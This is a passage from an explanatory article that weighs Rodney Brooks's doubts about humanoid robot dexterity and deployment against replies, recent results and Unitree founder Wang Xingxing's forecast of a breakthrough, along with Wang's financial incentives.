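Brooks illustrates this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

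Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A policy reacts to each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan, such as finding the keys at the bottom of a bag, and use touch to adjust it. He suggests, with less confidence, that learning itself may be the wrong approach.

He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He discloses a financial interest in the subject. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors had asked him why anyone would want them when humanoids were about to take over.

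### What are the replies?

One reader of the essay pointed out that language models learned to use words without seeing or feeling the things those words describe, so perhaps robots could learn dexterity without touch. The comparison is reasonable, but text contains many descriptions of the world, whereas video doesn't show how hard fingers press. A model can infer some of this pressure when a sponge bends or a bag wrinkles, but almost none when the object is a rigid glass.

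Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she couldn't do everything a factory worker does, such as finding an object by feel inside a bag. He accepted that other sensors might replace some of what touch provides, but argued that ordinary cameras alone would not be enough.

Brooks had cited fifteen tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a "humanoid Olympics", such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. The most important reply came from Physical Intelligence, which soon reported top-level "gold medal" results in three of the five categories and silver in the other two. Its robots had no force sensors, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators".

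This is strong evidence against Brooks on what robots can do without touch, but much weaker evidence that they can do it in unfamiliar settings. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) noted that the robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. It was also about five times slower than a person, and its average success rate across the tasks was only about 52%. Brooks had written that robot hands could do one task in a video and still fail to generalise, and that part of his argument still holds.

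People who control robots remotely usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Yet the operators in the RoboDojo experiments never failed with the real robots, so detailed touch probably wasn't essential for those tasks. But the operators could interpret what they saw using a lifetime of experience with how objects feel, which a robot model trained only on video lacks.

GPT-6 Astra's results with force measurements showed that touch still helps a great deal when a task depends on contact. They support Brooks's view that touch matters, but they also suggest that fairly crude touch sensing can be useful, even without a hand that has 17,000 sensors. Wang Xiaogang's team is already collecting touch data by recording people with force and tactile sensors as well as cameras, according to TMTPost's *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (2025).

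Brooks's ten-year forecast for profitable work looks doubtful. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. The connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag, so the task takes at least some dexterity. CATL's claim doesn't show that the robots save money, but they are evidently much closer to doing so than Brooks expected.

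Some of his other objections are also out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids ran for only minutes on a battery, couldn't recharge themselves and hadn't demonstrated any practical work. Agibot's G2 now drives itself to a charging dock and works on production lines, although it has wheels instead of legs. He is still right that humanoids can't physically support an elderly person.

Homes are harder to judge. In mid-2026 Brooks said nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around ordinary American homes, with their steps and clutter, and that the "homes" in company videos resembled film sets. Rivière and Denain are more positive about what robots can do once they are in a room. They found that Physical Intelligence's models could fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes, and rated these the household tasks closest to real use. But they found little evidence that robots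 could transfer other household skills to new places.

Brooks and Wang could both be right, because they set different standards. Brooks asks whether a robot can match human hands. Wang's criterion allows a robot to fail at 20% of tasks, which could include nearly all those that require delicate touch, and sets no time limit. A robot with a poor sense of touch might still finish a task slowly, as the woman with numb fingertips did when she lit the match. Rivière and Denain think a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be worth having, because it could work while its owner was out.

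### Could robots spread as ChatGPT did?

OpenAI could offer ChatGPT to anyone who already had a phone or a computer. Brooks points out in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that another copy of a program costs almost nothing. A robot maker has to supply the machine as well as the software.

The comparison is partly right, because if Unitree developed a model that met the 80/80 criterion, it could send the model over the internet to the thousands of G1s it has already sold. But most of those robots belong to laboratories and performers, and a robot 1.3 metres tall can't reach many kitchen shelves, so almost every household would need a new robot.

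Someone would then have to repair the robots. A chatbot company can fix a fault for all its users at once, but a technician has to replace a worn finger joint in person. If a million households each owned a robot that needed one repair visit a year, and a technician made four visits a day for 230 days a year, the manufacturer would need about 1,100 technicians. If the robots broke down once a month, it would need about 13,000.

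A robot's mistakes are also more serious than a chatbot's. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a robot may drop a glass before anyone can intervene. If a million robots each did 20 tasks a day and injured someone once in every million tasks, they would cause 20 injuries a day.

Large robots are especially difficult to make safe. If a designer doubles every dimension of a robot, its volume and weight increase eightfold. Scaling the 35-kilogram G1 up to the H2's height in this way would give

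35 × (1.8 ÷ 1.3)³ ≈ 93 kilograms.

Unitree kept the H2's weight to about 70 kg, but the energy of a fall depends on weight times height, so a falling H2 would still release nearly three times as much as a falling G1. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot, and many living rooms are too small for that. Lighter robots are safer but can lift less.

A reader who seemed to speak for the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics told Brooks that a robot safe enough to work beside people in industry was at most 24 months away, which would be by about autumn 2027. Brooks was skeptical. Even if the reader is right, robots would be certified for factories before they were certified for homes with small children.

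Self-driving cars show how long a working machine can take to come into wide use. Brooks attended a talk in 1987 about a car that had driven itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks estimates that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer.

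ChatGPT is an exception to his estimate for software, since such models became common in workplaces and homes around the world in less than four years. Humanoids might also spread faster than self-driving cars, because many can start work in places closed to the public. But Wang Xingxing expects widespread use five to ten years after a breakthrough, and Wang Xiaogang expects it after four to five. Both would be fast for a machine that has to share a home with people. Even if a robot meets the 80/80 criterion in 2027, humanoids could still be rare in homes in 2032.

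### How credible is Wang's own forecast?

Wang knows humanoid hardware as well as almost anyone. He built his first robots himself, and Unitree can try a new AI model on several kinds of robot soon after the model's release. The company has also put robots in car factories and tested them in homes, according to China Daily, so he has probably seen many failures that videos don't show. His 80/80 criterion is more specific than most of his competitors' forecasts.

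This experience is most useful for judging the mismatch between models and robots. Wang's opinion that better sensors and motors could come quickly deserves weight. But his shorter timetable depends heavily on GPT-7, which another company is developing, and knowing about motors doesn't help him predict how well that model will handle an unfamiliar object.

Wang also has strong reasons to sound optimistic. Much of his wealth is in Unitree shares, and he made his main October forecast at a Unitree conference. The prospect of an early breakthrough would help the company sell robots now, because many of its customers are developers who buy a G1 hoping that better AI will soon make it useful.

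The August forecast complicates this explanation. The day after the listing, when investors were paying close attention, Wang said the breakthrough might take as long as ten years. The shares fell 11% that day. His remarks didn't help the price, but they may not have caused the fall, since the shares had risen so far the day before. An executive who cared only about the share price would have given the October forecast in August. But caution may also have helped the company, because a newly listed company can get into trouble if it promises too much.

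The timing in October looks more convenient. When Wang brought his forecast forward in Shanghai on 12 October, Unitree's shares had lost around half their value since their first day of trading, and they kept falling for another three days. An innocent explanation is that GPT-6 had given him new evidence. Independent tests confirmed that it controlled robots far better than its predecessor.

That evidence justifies predicting an earlier breakthrough in the fastest scenario. It gives much less support for moving the slowest scenario several years earlier, as Wang did, because GPT-6 Astra still fails at most tasks that need precision.
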